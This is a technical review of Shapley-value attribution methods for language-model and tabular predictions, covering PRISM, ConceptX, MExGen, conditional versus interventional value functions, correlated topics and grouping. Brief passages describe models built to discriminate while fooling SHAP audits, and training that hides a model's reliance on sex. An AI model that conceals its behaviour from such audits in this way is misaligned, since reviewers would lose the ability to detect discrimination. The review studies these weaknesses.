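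To measure one factor, PRISM puts all the factors in a random order and treats those before it as the background, S. A single prompt then presents two cases, S alone and S with the factor added, and the model estimates the probability for both. Nan and colleagues argue that the individual estimates may be inaccurate while the relation between them is reliable. They cite studies in which models were better at ranking and comparing than at estimating absolute values.

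PRISM measures the difference between the two estimates in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The factor's contribution is the average difference over K random backgrounds:

φᵢ = (1/K) Σ [ log-odds of p(S ∪ {i}) − log-odds of p(S) ]

PRISM adds all the contributions to a base value φ₀ and converts the total back into a probability:

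p = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ₀ + Σφᵢ))

The base can be the log-odds of the event in the population, or 0 if nobody has a better figure.

For tabular data, PRISM fills in missing fields with a reference person's values, to avoid the bias that entering "unknown" would introduce. In the stroke example, the reference person is a 40-year-old man who has never smoked and has no hypertension or heart disease.

| Factor | Patient | Reference | Contribution |
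|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Yes | No | 1.64 |
| Age | 82 | 40 | 1.17 |
| Smoking | Smokes | Never smoked | 0.85 |
| Heart disease | Yes | No | 0.66 |
| Gender | Female | Male | −0.08 |
| Five other factors | | | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 4.240 |

The base is −4.595, the log-odds of 1%. Adding 4.240 gives −0.355, which is a probability of 0.41. The patient did have a stroke.

Marital status and rural residence get zero attribution only because the patient matches the reference person on both. Her type of work, glucose level and body mass index differ from the reference person's, so their zeros give some information about the model.

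The figure of 0.41 also depends heavily on the base of 1%. When Nan and colleagues asked the model about the reference person five times, its answers averaged 0.1%. With that base, the same contributions give a probability of 0.065. Nan and colleagues correctly note that the base doesn't affect their measures of ranking accuracy, because changing it shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. But a patient who hears "41%" will take it as her risk, not as a position in a ranking. The prompts also ask for ratings from 1 to 10, and the paper doesn't explain how these ratings become probabilities.

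PRISM's prompts for prose also give the model the factor that is supposed to be absent. In an experiment on apple prices, a single prompt gives the background, asks for a rating, introduces the new factor, and asks for a second rating. A language model receives the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so its input already includes the new factor when it gives the first rating. The comparison works only if the model can disregard that factor in the first rating. A less serious problem is that the prompt tells the model to keep the original rating unless the new information directly influences the estimate, which probably turns some small effects into exact zeros.

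The rule against overlap is hard to enforce too. Production and storage are separate factors for apples, but the storage summary for Granny Smith apples mentions that production is up. Removing the production summary therefore leaves its main point in the text. Factors that share no sentences can still be correlated, as income and employment are.

### Which answer do the contributions explain?

In another experiment, Nan and colleagues predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using doctors' discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. For one patient who did return, the model gave a probability of 0.35 when asked directly. PRISM split the notes into eight factors and rebuilt a probability of 0.79 from them. In log-odds, these are −0.62 and 1.32.

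PRISM calculates the 0.79 by adding up the contributions, so they explain that number and can't be a division of the 0.35. If PRISM used one fixed score for each coalition, took its base from the empty coalition's score, and averaged over all orders, the Shapley efficiency property would make the total match the score for the full set of factors. Instead, it makes fresh calls for each comparison, draws separate backgrounds for each factor, and may take its base from elsewhere. The direct question also differs from the paired questions. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantee doesn't carry over to probabilities that a language model writes out as text.

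Mixing up the two answers can be misleading. In a football example, the model, when asked directly, gave Manchester City a 65% chance of beating Tottenham at home. PRISM's contributions were 0.47 for squad quality, 0.15 for recent form, −0.41 for previous meetings, −0.45 for absent players and 0 for external conditions. They add up to −0.24, which with a base of 0 gives 44%. Using these numbers to explain the 65% would suggest that the evidence as a whole counted against City, although the model favoured City. City lost, but one match is very weak evidence that 44% was the better estimate.

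Better predictions wouldn't show that PRISM's contributions explain the model's direct answer. In a test of GPT-4.1-mini on 200 patients, PRISM beat direct questions on two of three accuracy measures. On the third, the chance that a patient who returned gets a higher score than one who didn't, PRISM reached 0.630, against 0.641 for the average of five direct answers. It did better on that measure for three of four tabular datasets. These results bear on whether a hospital should use the rebuilt probability. If it does, the contributions fully account for the final addition, though each one comes from a model whose reasoning is hidden. If the hospital uses the direct answer instead, the bar chart explains a different predictor.

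The direct answers are coarse, which is a reason to avoid them. Nan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini often answered 0.35 or 0.65 for quite different patients, so a factor could make a real difference to a case without changing the answer.

### Other ways to replace text and score the answer

ConceptX, Amara and colleagues' method, works with single content words and leaves words such as "the" in place. To take a word out, it deletes the word, replaces it with a neutral one suggested by GPT-4o mini, or replaces it with an antonym. These options measure different effects. Changing "permanent contract" to "temporary contract" measures the distance between two opposites, which can be much larger than the effect of not mentioning the contract.

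Amara and colleagues tested the replacements by using each version of ConceptX to find the most influential word in a film review, then deleting that word and measuring how far the predicted sentiment moved. For Mistral-7B, the neutral version did best, with a shift of 0.253, compared with 0.247 for removal and 0.232 for antonyms. For Gemma-3-4B, the order reversed, with 0.297 for antonyms, 0.281 for removal and 0.252 for neutral words. In a test on harmful prompts, deleting the word found with the removal version cut the rate of successful attacks from 0.463 to 0.242, compared with 0.281 for the neutral version. More careful replacement therefore had no consistent advantage.

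Monteiro Paes and colleagues reached a similar view with their method, MExGen, which drops the absent text. Filling the gaps with words predicted by BERT, an older language model, had no measurable benefit over using an empty string. But both groups worked mostly with small pieces of text. Deleting a whole topic leaves a larger gap, and the surrounding sections may give the model more clues about what was removed.

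The choice of score can change which passages rank as important, even when the method of removing them stays the same. ConceptX scores each new answer by its similarity to a target, which can be the original answer, a reference text, or a single word such as "woman". To test the effect of the target, Amara and colleagues wrote prompts that include "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gendered word first nearly twice as often when that word was the target as when the original answer was. In two experiments with MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 between rankings from log probability and rankings from scores based on the text alone, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

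Chen and Guo use the reference-input version of the value function, known as the baseline Shapley value. In their simplest examples, every coalition is a real sentence. They gave a classifier the description "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" and took out "AI" and "lending" in turn. Its probabilities for the technology sector were:

| Text | Probability of technology |
|---|---|
| The company is a leading marketplace. | 0.24 |
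| The company is a leading AI marketplace. | 0.82 |
| The company is a leading lending marketplace. | 0.05 |
| The company is a leading AI lending marketplace. | 0.56 |

"AI" adds 0.58 without "lending" and 0.51 with it, so its Shapley value is about 0.55. The value for "lending" is about −0.22. Anyone can check the model inputs used to compute each number.

Their experiments on company reports use a sixth kind of removal, in which the full text stays in the input and the model estimates the score it would give if some headings were missing. They asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risks that Silicon Valley Bank disclosed in its annual report for 2022, which has six risk headings and so 64 coalitions. The prompt contains the full disclosure, lists all 64 combinations, and asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each, with a required score of 0 for the empty set. The model therefore still sees the credit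 section when it scores a combination that leaves credit out.

The average total was 10.0, of which credit risks received 4.04, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors 0.22. Chen and Guo take the low figure for general risks as a sign that the model recognised generic language, but the prompt told the model to score generic statements 0, which may explain some of the result. Fixing the score for the empty set at zero is also a problem, because the model may know that the bank collapsed in March 2023, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT-5.2. If the model would rate this bank as risky without reading anything, the fixed zero hides that and spreads the effect over the six headings.

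Chen and Guo's third company report, on the shoe company Crocs, is evidence that imagined removal can go wrong. They used the 2020 text as the reference input for 2021, so each contribution measures a change in risk over the year. When they requested all the comparisons in one prompt, the model labeled one year riskier and then gave every coalition the same sign. They then switched to a separate prompt for each coalition. Total risk rose by 5.33 over the year, but the economy heading, which mainly concerned the pandemic, got −0.70. They kept the single prompt for Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo, where every coalition should score zero or more. A wrong sign couldn't reveal the problem there, but the scores may still depend on the full report.

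### The cost of many coalitions

An exact Shapley value needs a score for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions of n topics, so twenty topics need more than a million scores. Chen and Guo note that large US companies use five risk headings on average, which makes 32 coalitions. That is feasible even though the risk section runs to about 13.5 pages. The single-prompt calculation took about 10 seconds for Silicon Valley Bank, while separate prompts took just over two minutes for Crocs. The single prompt therefore saves a good deal of time, but it never removes the text.

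With more topics, analysts usually sample random orders, add the topics one by one in each order, and average each topic's marginal contributions. Each order needs n + 1 scores, and the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the loan example, ten random orders would give debts a typical error of 0.003, because its marginal contribution is nearly the same in every order. Employment would have a typical error of about 0.025, as large as the gap between its value and that of income, because its average depends on how often it happens to come before income in the sample. Sampling is therefore least accurate for overlapping topics, whose credit is also the hardest to interpret.

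PRISM draws K backgrounds for each of m factors, so it needs mK paired comparisons. The stroke data have ten factors and use ten backgrounds, which makes 100 comparisons per patient. Nan and colleagues put all ten comparisons for a factor into one table, so each patient needs only about ten prompts and takes 93 seconds on average. The apple forecasts use longer text and a separate prompt for each comparison. Each forecast takes about 330 seconds, with seven factors and only five backgrounds.

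ConceptX also samples coalitions, but it scores a word by taking the average score of the sampled coalitions that contain it and subtracting the average of those that don't. If every coalition in the loan table counted equally, this would give income 0.135, employment 0.110 and debts −0.135. These are close to the Shapley values, but they add up to 0.11 instead of 0.10 because the Shapley formula gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions. Amara and colleagues report that ignoring function words halves the computing time, though the number of possible coalitions still grows exponentially.

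MExGen saves calls by removing only a few neighbouring pieces of text at a time. For a piece s, its Shapley-like version considers the pieces within a fixed distance, N, and removes at most K of them together:

score of s = 1/(K + 1) × Σ [ v(without A) − v(without A and s) ] / C(|N|, |A|)

The sum runs over every set A of at most K pieces from N, and C(|N|, |A|) is the number of sets with |A| pieces. The number of model calls now grows in proportion to the document's length. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the number of calls further by splitting only the most important units.

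One test of the rankings deleted the highest-ranked pieces and measured how much the log probability of the original answer fell. On one set of news summaries, the Shapley-like version scored 13.8 and plain leave-one-out scored 13.1, where higher is better, so the extra calls helped little in finding the passages that matter most. This test doesn't measure how well a method divides credit between overlapping topics. For that task, the restriction to neighbours has the same weakness as the sliding window. If the applicant describes her income on page 1 and her job on page 9, the method never removes the two together.

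## What happens to the numbers when two topics are correlated?

When two topics are independent, the interventional and conditional value functions give the same scores, because neither topic gives information about the other. When the topics are correlated, one function can give a topic a score of zero, implying that the topic doesn't matter to the model, while the other gives it a nonzero score.

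### Credit for a topic that the model doesn't read

Suppose an analyst rates the income and employment sections of every application on a standardised scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the two ratings x₁ and x₂, and their correlation r. The bank's model reads only income:

f = 6x₁

The applicant scores 1 on both topics, so the model's output is 6. The average output is 0, which leaves 6 points to divide between the topics.

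When income is absent, its average rating is 0 under the interventional value function. Under the conditional one, it is the average for applicants with the same employment rating, which is r × x₂ if the two ratings follow a joint normal distribution. Here that is r. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, show that for a linear model v(S) is simply the output with each absent feature set to its conditional average. That gives these scores:

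| Topics present | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 6 | 6 |
| Employment | 0 | 6r |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The interventional Shapley values are 6 for income and 0 for employment, whatever the correlation. The conditional values are:

income: ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6r) = 6 − 3r

employment: ½ × (6r − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 3r

At a correlation of r = 0.8, income gets 3.6 and employment gets 2.4, so employment receives 40% of the credit even though the model does not use it. Employment's share is 10% at r = 0.2 and approaches 50% as r approaches 1.

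Employment gets all its credit from the order in which it comes first. Someone who learns only that the applicant has a good job should raise their estimate of the model's output from 0 to 4.8, because people with good jobs tend to have good incomes. Once they know her income, learning about her job should not change their estimate. The value of 2.4 correctly measures how informative the employment section is about the output, but rewriting that section would not change the output.

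The unread topic can appear to count against an applicant. Employment's conditional value is 3r × x₂. If an applicant has a good income (x₁ = 1) but a poor employment record (x₂ = −1), then at r = 0.8 employment gets −2.4 and income gets 8.4. A bar chart of these values would make it look as if the bank had marked her down for her employment record.

If the model uses both topics, correlation moves their values closer together. Chen and colleagues give the example of the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with every feature set to 1. With independent features, the values are 1, 2 and 3. A correlation of 0.8 between the second and third features changes the conditional values to 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Chen and colleagues also found that sampled estimates of the conditional values converge more slowly when the correlation is higher.

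Correlation can also affect interventional values, but in other ways. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, trained small neural networks on artificial data from a formula that includes the product x₁x₂. When they made the two features positively correlated, the SHAP values shrank because the correlation raised the average prediction over the reference data, leaving a smaller difference to divide among the features. With uncorrelated reference data, the values looked much as they had before. In another experiment, they added redundant and irrelevant features and trained a new network. The values for the original features changed, and adding up the parts of the new explanation didn't recover the original values. This result is harder to interpret because the new network may actually have used the redundant features.

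### Shares of explained variance

An economist who wants to know which topics predict repayment would divide R², the proportion of the variation in repayment that a regression explains, among the topics. For each coalition S, she fits a new regression that uses only the topics in S, and v(S) is that regression's R².

Suppose that income explains 10% of the variation in repayment, and that employment is correlated with repayment only through its correlation with income. A regression on employment alone then has an R² of r² × 10%, or 6.4 percentage points at r = 0.8. A regression on both topics explains 10 points, no more than income alone. The Shapley shares are:

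employment: ½ × r²R² + ½ × 0 = r²R²/2 = 3.2 points

income: R² − r²R²/2 = 6.8 points

Employment receives almost a third of the explained variance, even though its coefficient is zero in the regression on both topics. This share depends on r² instead of r, so it falls faster than the credit for a single output as the correlation weakens. At r = 0.5, employment would get 25% of the credit for the single output above but only 12.5% of the explained variance.

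Statisticians divided R² this way long before anyone used the Shapley value to explain machine-learning models. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* traces the practice to Lindeman, Merenda and Gold (1980) and Grömping (2007), who wrote about the relative importance of predictors in regression. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites Kruskal (1987) and Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) for the same idea. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja applied the Shapley value to single predictions, again by retraining the model on every subset of features. Lv's study of stock analysts' reports also divides explained variation, so a topic can receive credit because it is correlated with a more useful one.

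The 3.2 points are reasonable for the economist, because the employment records would still explain 6.4 points of the variation if they were all she could buy. The figure is misleading only when someone reads it as a description of what the regression on both topics uses.

Refitting a model and using the conditional value function are closely related. In the first example, the best prediction of 6x₁ from employment alone is 6r × x₂, which is also the conditional score for employment. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested this connection on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 combinations of those ten features and calculated each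 feature's average gain in accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. Frye and colleagues also show that, for a model that has learned the true probabilities, the conditional value function depends only on the data. Conditional values therefore reveal less about how a particular model works as that model gets better.

### Three models that agree on every real application

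As r approaches 1, the two ratings become identical, so income and employment are fully redundant. Consider three models that the bank might be using:

- The first reads only income: 6x₁.
- The second gives both topics equal weight: 3x₁ + 3x₂.
- The third uses whichever topic is better: 6 max(x₁, x₂).

All three return 6 for the applicant, and they give the same output for every application in which the ratings match. The table gives their Shapley values, with income first, and their outputs after the analyst replaces one topic with a reference input of 0.

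| Model | Conditional values | Interventional values | Output without income | Output without employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x₁ | 3, 3 | 6, 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3x₁ + 3x₂ | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 max(x₁, x₂) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6 | 6 |

The conditional values can't differ between the models. Each rating determines the other, so v(S) is 6 for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever topic is added first gets all 6 points, and averaging over the two orders gives each topic 3.

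The interventional values distinguish the first model from the other two, but not those two from each other. In the second model, each topic adds 3 points whether it comes first or second. In the third, a topic adds 6 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average is also 3. Another reference input that gave both topics the same rating wouldn't distinguish these two models either, because both treat the topics alike, and symmetry and efficiency then require an equal split.

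If the bank tells the applicant that income contributed 3 points, she may expect to lose 3 points by leaving it at the reference level. That is correct for the second model, but under the third she would lose nothing. Leave-one-out scores do distinguish the three models, but both scores are zero for the third, so they don't show that removing both topics lowers the model's output by 6 points. The interaction between the topics also distinguishes the second model, where it is 0, from the third, where it is −6.

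An analyst can't discover any of this from ordinary applications, because the three models give identical answers to them. She has to test an application in which income and employment don't match, and she may never see a real one like it. Researchers disagree about whether such inputs should be used to calculate attributions.

### The case against crediting unread features

The dispute grew out of a mismatch between SHAP's definition and its program. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined its value function as conditional. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, their program treated the features as independent and drew values for absent ones from the whole dataset, which made it interventional in practice. In 2019, Aas and colleagues set out to improve the program so that it better matched the definition. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature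 relevance quantification in explainable AI*, thought the definition was wrong and the program already right, and they wrote partly to discourage such improvements.

Their simplest example is the function f = x₁ with two binary features that are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average. The conditional Shapley value of each feature is ¼, although the function does not depend on the second one.

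Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for interventional values. They distinguish the features of a real person from the inputs that someone enters into a program. A better job may bring a person a higher income, but the program's output depends only on its inputs, and a clerk can change the job field without changing the income field. Changing one input therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and the interventional value function draws from that distribution. The argument needs no assumptions about how jobs and incomes affect each other outside the program. It seems convincing if the question is what the model's output depends on.

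In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar objection using data on 442 diabetes patients. They fitted a linear model of disease progression that used three of the ten available features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that this could mislead a fairness review by suggesting that a model used a forbidden feature when it did not.

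They also found that the conditional method can fail when few records match. The most direct estimate of v(S) averages the model's output over all records that agree with the applicant's on the features in S. If each of her values is unique, the only matching record is her own. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same Shapley value. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise gave body mass index and sex identical Shapley values. With prose, the problem would arise without added noise, because no two applicants write the same employment section. The analyst would have to decide which sections are similar enough to count as matches, and in the diabetes data different similarity thresholds gave different attributions.

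### The case against implausible inputs

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be close to the model's actual output when someone knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the estimate from those features that minimises the squared error. At r = 0.8, someone who has read only our applicant's employment section should expect an output of 4.8, so the interventional score of 0 is a much worse estimate.

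One study compared several ways of estimating conditional values with the original SHAP program. For a linear model with three normally distributed features, every alternative was more accurate than the program once the correlation passed 0.05. With ten features that had skewed distributions, the program's average error was 1.182, against 0.199 for the best alternative. The researchers also trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, and added up the values within twelve groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under the original program.

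The simulations can't show which method is right, because each group measured error against the quantity it had already chosen to estimate. Aas and colleagues used exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues ran similar comparisons for linear models and found that interventional values had lower error, but they measured error against each coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the interventional value for a linear model. For the applicant in the two-topic example, the right answer is 3.6 and 2.4 by the first standard and 6 and 0 by the second.

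Frye and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they built data for which they knew the correct explanation in advance. Each record had 20 features. In a normal record, all 20 were noisy copies of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were noisy copies of the opposite number. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest values. Interventional values were wrong about a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional values were wrong far less often.

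The interventional values failed because drawing absent features from other records creates outliers. If the features in S follow 0 and the replacements follow 1, the mixed record looks abnormal even when both original records were normal. The interventional values do describe the model's behaviour, but mostly on records that would never occur, and in this case that obscured why the model had flagged the actual record.

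Such mixtures can also distort a feature's average importance. In a dataset of abalone, a shellfish, four weight measurements and three length measurements were tightly correlated. Interventional values gave one measurement a large negative share of the model's accuracy, as if the model would have done better without it. The conditional shares were all positive.

Frye and colleagues' other main objection is that a developer can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The altered model gave the same predictions as the original for more than 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the two models' conditional values remained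 similar.

Sundararajan and Najmi regard this same behaviour as a false alarm. Which description fits depends on what the reviewer wants to know. The interventional zero is correct if she is asking whether changing the recorded sex would change the prediction, but the conditional value is more useful if she is asking whether predictions still vary with sex. Even then, she would need further tests to tell whether the model infers people's sex from other fields or relies on something like working hours, which may differ between men and women for other reasons.

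### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues favour different versions for different purposes. They describe the choice as whether an attribution should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their loan experiment illustrates being true to the model, as the predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

That result was certain in advance because Chen and colleagues used a logistic regression. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so resetting one feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional value. No other ranking could lower the log-odds faster. The experiment shows that the difference is large on real loan data, but it isn't an independent test of the interventional method.

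In the other experiment, which concerns the data, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value, because a gene the regression had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene it had kept.

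The researchers found a simpler solution to the same problem, which was to replace the Lasso model with an Elastic Net regression. Elastic Net tends to share weight among correlated predictors, and its interventional values recovered the true genes about as well as the Lasso's conditional values. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who cares about the genes and not about a particular regression may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method. A loan applicant can't do this, because they need an explanation of the model the bank actually used.

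*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes a similar position. It matches different ways of filling in absent features to different purposes, and describes the differences between them as "in no sense normative". This seems right about the mathematics, but a bank that has promised to explain its model's decision has already chosen a purpose.

### An objection to both versions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes the choice as a catch-22. The conditional version requires a separate model of how the features are related, which may have little to do with the model the analyst wants to explain. It also makes the attribution depend on which features she lists. In the two-topic example with r = 1, income gets all 6 points if it is the only topic listed, but 3 if employment is also listed, although the bank's model is the same. Chen and colleagues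 observed this in their mortality model when they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list and the importance of the other features fell.

The interventional version avoids this problem but relies on inputs that may be impossible. In the paper's example, a feature x₃ is always the product of x₁ and x₂, so replacing x₃ while keeping the other two makes the values inconsistent. The same can happen with a loan application that lists income, debts and the ratio between them. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's output on them may be arbitrary, yet it affects the explanation of an ordinary application. The paper also cites Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

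Chen and colleagues match the version of Shapley values to the purpose, which answers the claim that having to choose a version makes the values useless. But an analyst with good reasons to prefer interventional values still has to check that the altered inputs are plausible.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that uses both the model's output and each input's probability, so implausible inputs count for less. The values then add up to the change in the product of the output and the input's probability density, rather than the change in the output alone. A feature the model doesn't use can still get credit, because the method guarantees zero only for a feature that affects neither the output nor the density.

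### Names that hide the choice

A paper that reports "SHAP values" may mean either the conditional or the interventional version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* lists TreeSHAP, a program for tree-based models, as conditional. But Frye and colleagues found that its values roughly followed the interventional ones, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) says that TreeSHAP implements the interventional version. Some of this confusion may come from changes to the software, since Janzing and colleagues note that the developers had revised their tree program in line with the interventional view.

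The word "interventional" is ambiguous too. Janzing and colleagues use it for changes to a program's inputs, which is also its meaning in the loan example. *Rational Shapley Values* and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) use it for a third method, which fills in absent features according to what causes what in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calls this third method "causal" to avoid the ambiguity. In the example with r = 0.8, the third method would give employment 2.4 points if good jobs cause high incomes, and none if high incomes cause good jobs.

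Researchers still haven't settled on one version of Shapley values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) is about the choice between conditional and marginal values ("marginal" is another name for what this report calls interventional). Biccari and colleagues (2026) define SHAP through conditional expectations, as Lundberg and Lee did.

### When a language model fills in the missing topic

So far, "unread" has meant that a topic never affects the output. But a language model may ignore the employment section when the application states an income, yet use it to guess the income when the analyst has deleted that figure, as in the nurse example. If its guesses match the real pattern at r = 0.8, employment gets 2.4 points, as it did under the conditional value function.

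This time the credit reflects something the model does, because the model would use the employment section if the income section were missing. When both sections are present, though, the applicant could rewrite her employment section without changing the output. The value of 2.4 averages over both situations, so she can't tell from it which one applies to her. The analyst can find out by changing the employment section while leaving the stated income in place.

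## How much does the answer depend on how the topics were drawn?

An analyst who has chosen a value function still has to decide what the topics are. Her choice can change every number in the attribution, even though it can't change what the bank's model depends on, since the model receives the same application whether she lists three topics or twelve.

### Splitting one topic

Suppose the income section adds 6 points to an applicant's score and the savings section adds 2, and neither affects what the other adds. Their Shapley values are 6 and 2. The analyst then splits income into k smaller topics, such as salary, bonuses and rental income. If these are interchangeable, meaning that each makes the same marginal contribution to any coalition, the symmetry and efficiency axioms give each a value of 6/k.

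With two income topics, each gets 3 and still ranks above savings. With three, each gets 2 and ties with savings. With four, each gets 1.5, so savings becomes the top topic on the chart even though the model and the application haven't changed.

Each of the four income topics would get 1.5 points whether any one of them was enough for the full 6 points or all four were needed.

Splitting one topic can also change the value of another. Suppose the score rises by 2 extra points when the application covers both income and savings. With one income topic, savings gets 1 of those points. If income is split into four topics and any one of them is enough to produce the bonus, savings gets 1.6, because it comes after at least one income topic in four-fifths of the possible orderings. If the bonus requires all four, the five topics share it equally and savings gets 0.4.

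### Merging topics

Now suppose the income section, the employment section and an employer's letter are fully redundant, so any one of them alone adds the full 6 points. Each gets 2 points, so income and employment together get 4. If the analyst merges those two into a single topic called "work", two topics remain, each sufficient by itself, and each gets 3. Merging lowers the combined credit for income and employment from 4 points to 3 and raises the letter's from 2 to 3.

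Dividends, the amounts that coalitions add beyond the effects of their smaller subsets, show when this happens. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the Shapley value as giving each player an equal share of the dividends that the player helps to create. Take a coalition T with g topics from the group to be merged and h topics from outside it. Before the merger, the group holds g of the g + h equal shares in T's dividend. Afterwards it holds one of 1 + h. Subtracting one from the other gives:

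merged value − sum of separate values = −Σ d(T) × h(g − 1) / [(1 + h)(g + h)]

The sum runs over every coalition that includes at least one topic from the group. Coalitions with no outsiders (h = 0) contribute nothing to the difference, and neither do coalitions with only one group member. The merged value therefore equals the sum of the topics' separate values exactly when the weighted dividends of the remaining coalitions, which contain two or more group members and at least one outsider, add up to zero.

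In the example with the letter, the only such coalition contains all three topics. Its dividend is 6 and its weight is 1/6, which accounts for the lost point. In the original loan table, the coalition of all three topics has a dividend of −0.04, so merging income and employment raises their total only from 0.238 to 0.245. The change is small despite their overlap of −0.14 because that overlap lies entirely inside the merged group, and merging doesn't change its contribution to the total.

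*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) reaches a similar result for feature importance and suggests using the difference to measure higher-order interactions between groups. A large difference indicates such interactions in v, but a difference of zero doesn't rule them out, because they can cancel out.

The Shapley formula is linear in the value function v, so for a fixed list of topics, adding two value functions adds their attributions. Merging topics changes the list, and with it the orders over which the formula averages, so linearity doesn't guarantee that merging is exact.

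A linear model doesn't guarantee exactness either. For example, the model could be 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, where the three ratings have a mean of 0, are always equal, and are all 1 for this applicant. Under the conditional value function, any one rating determines the other two, so every coalition except the empty one scores 6. Merging two topics then reduces their total from 4 to 3. Under the interventional value function, each topic adds 2 regardless of which others are present, so the merged topic still gets 4.

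### Adding up word values or removing whole topics

An analyst can calculate a topic's value by adding up the Shapley values of its words, or by treating the topic as a single player and removing all its text at once. The two methods can give different answers for the reasons above.

In *X-MAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that detect spam and phishing. They calculate SHAP values for words, phrases and features such as message length, then use a matrix factorisation to find ten topics among the most influential features. They assign each feature to the topic where it has the largest weight, and add up the features' SHAP values to get each topic's contribution to a message. They analyse values that support "spam" separately from values that support "legitimate", so the two can't cancel within a topic.

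Their topic totals helped find the classifiers' mistakes. In one test on text messages, they measured how far each message's mix of topics was from the average mix for correctly detected spam. The average distance was 0.21 for correctly detected spam and 0.55 for legitimate messages that the classifier had flagged as spam. This is good evidence that the totals are useful for spotting errors, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful.

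If a topic's value is the sum of the values of its units of text, merging two topics adds their totals and leaves every other topic unchanged. But the totals still depend on how the analyst divided the text into units. Suppose an application states the applicant's income in one sentence and describes her job in three, and any one of the four sentences is enough for 6 points. Each sentence gets 1.5, so income gets 1.5 and employment gets 4.5. If the topics themselves are the players, each gets 3. Employment gets more than income when sentence values are added up only because it takes up more sentences.

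In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) treat groups of features as the players. With 50 features in five groups, this reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. They see no reason to prefer adding up the Shapley values of individual features, since the totals are generally not Shapley values of the game between groups and take longer to calculate. Grouping does save computation, but both methods start from proper Shapley values, and the Shapley axioms give no reason to prefer a game between groups over a game between features.

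Using the conditional value function, Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They say these conditions rarely hold in practice. With the interventional value function, the first condition is enough, because the score for one group's features then doesn't depend on which other groups are present.

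They also simulated ten features, divided into either three or five groups. For linear models, the difference between the methods grew with the correlation between features and tended to be larger with three groups. When they fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups, the methods differed only slightly when the correlation between groups was weak. This supports their suggestion to put strongly dependent features in the same group.

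Jullum and colleagues found a large difference between the two methods in a nonlinear model with interactions between groups, even when the features were independent. This is puzzling because each interaction involved only two features. If those features are independent and belong to different groups, both methods split their joint dividend in half, so there should be no difference. Sampling error may explain some of the result, since they estimated the averages from 1,000 random draws.

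Large groups can also make an explanation vague. In a car insurance example, Jullum and colleagues grouped 13 features as "personal information", including age, income, number of children who drive and distance to work. This group raised the predicted risk of a claim most for a single mother who drives 27 miles to work and has two children who drive. They find this unsurprising given her commute and the young drivers, but the group's value can't show that either was the reason.

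### Sentences that belong to two topics

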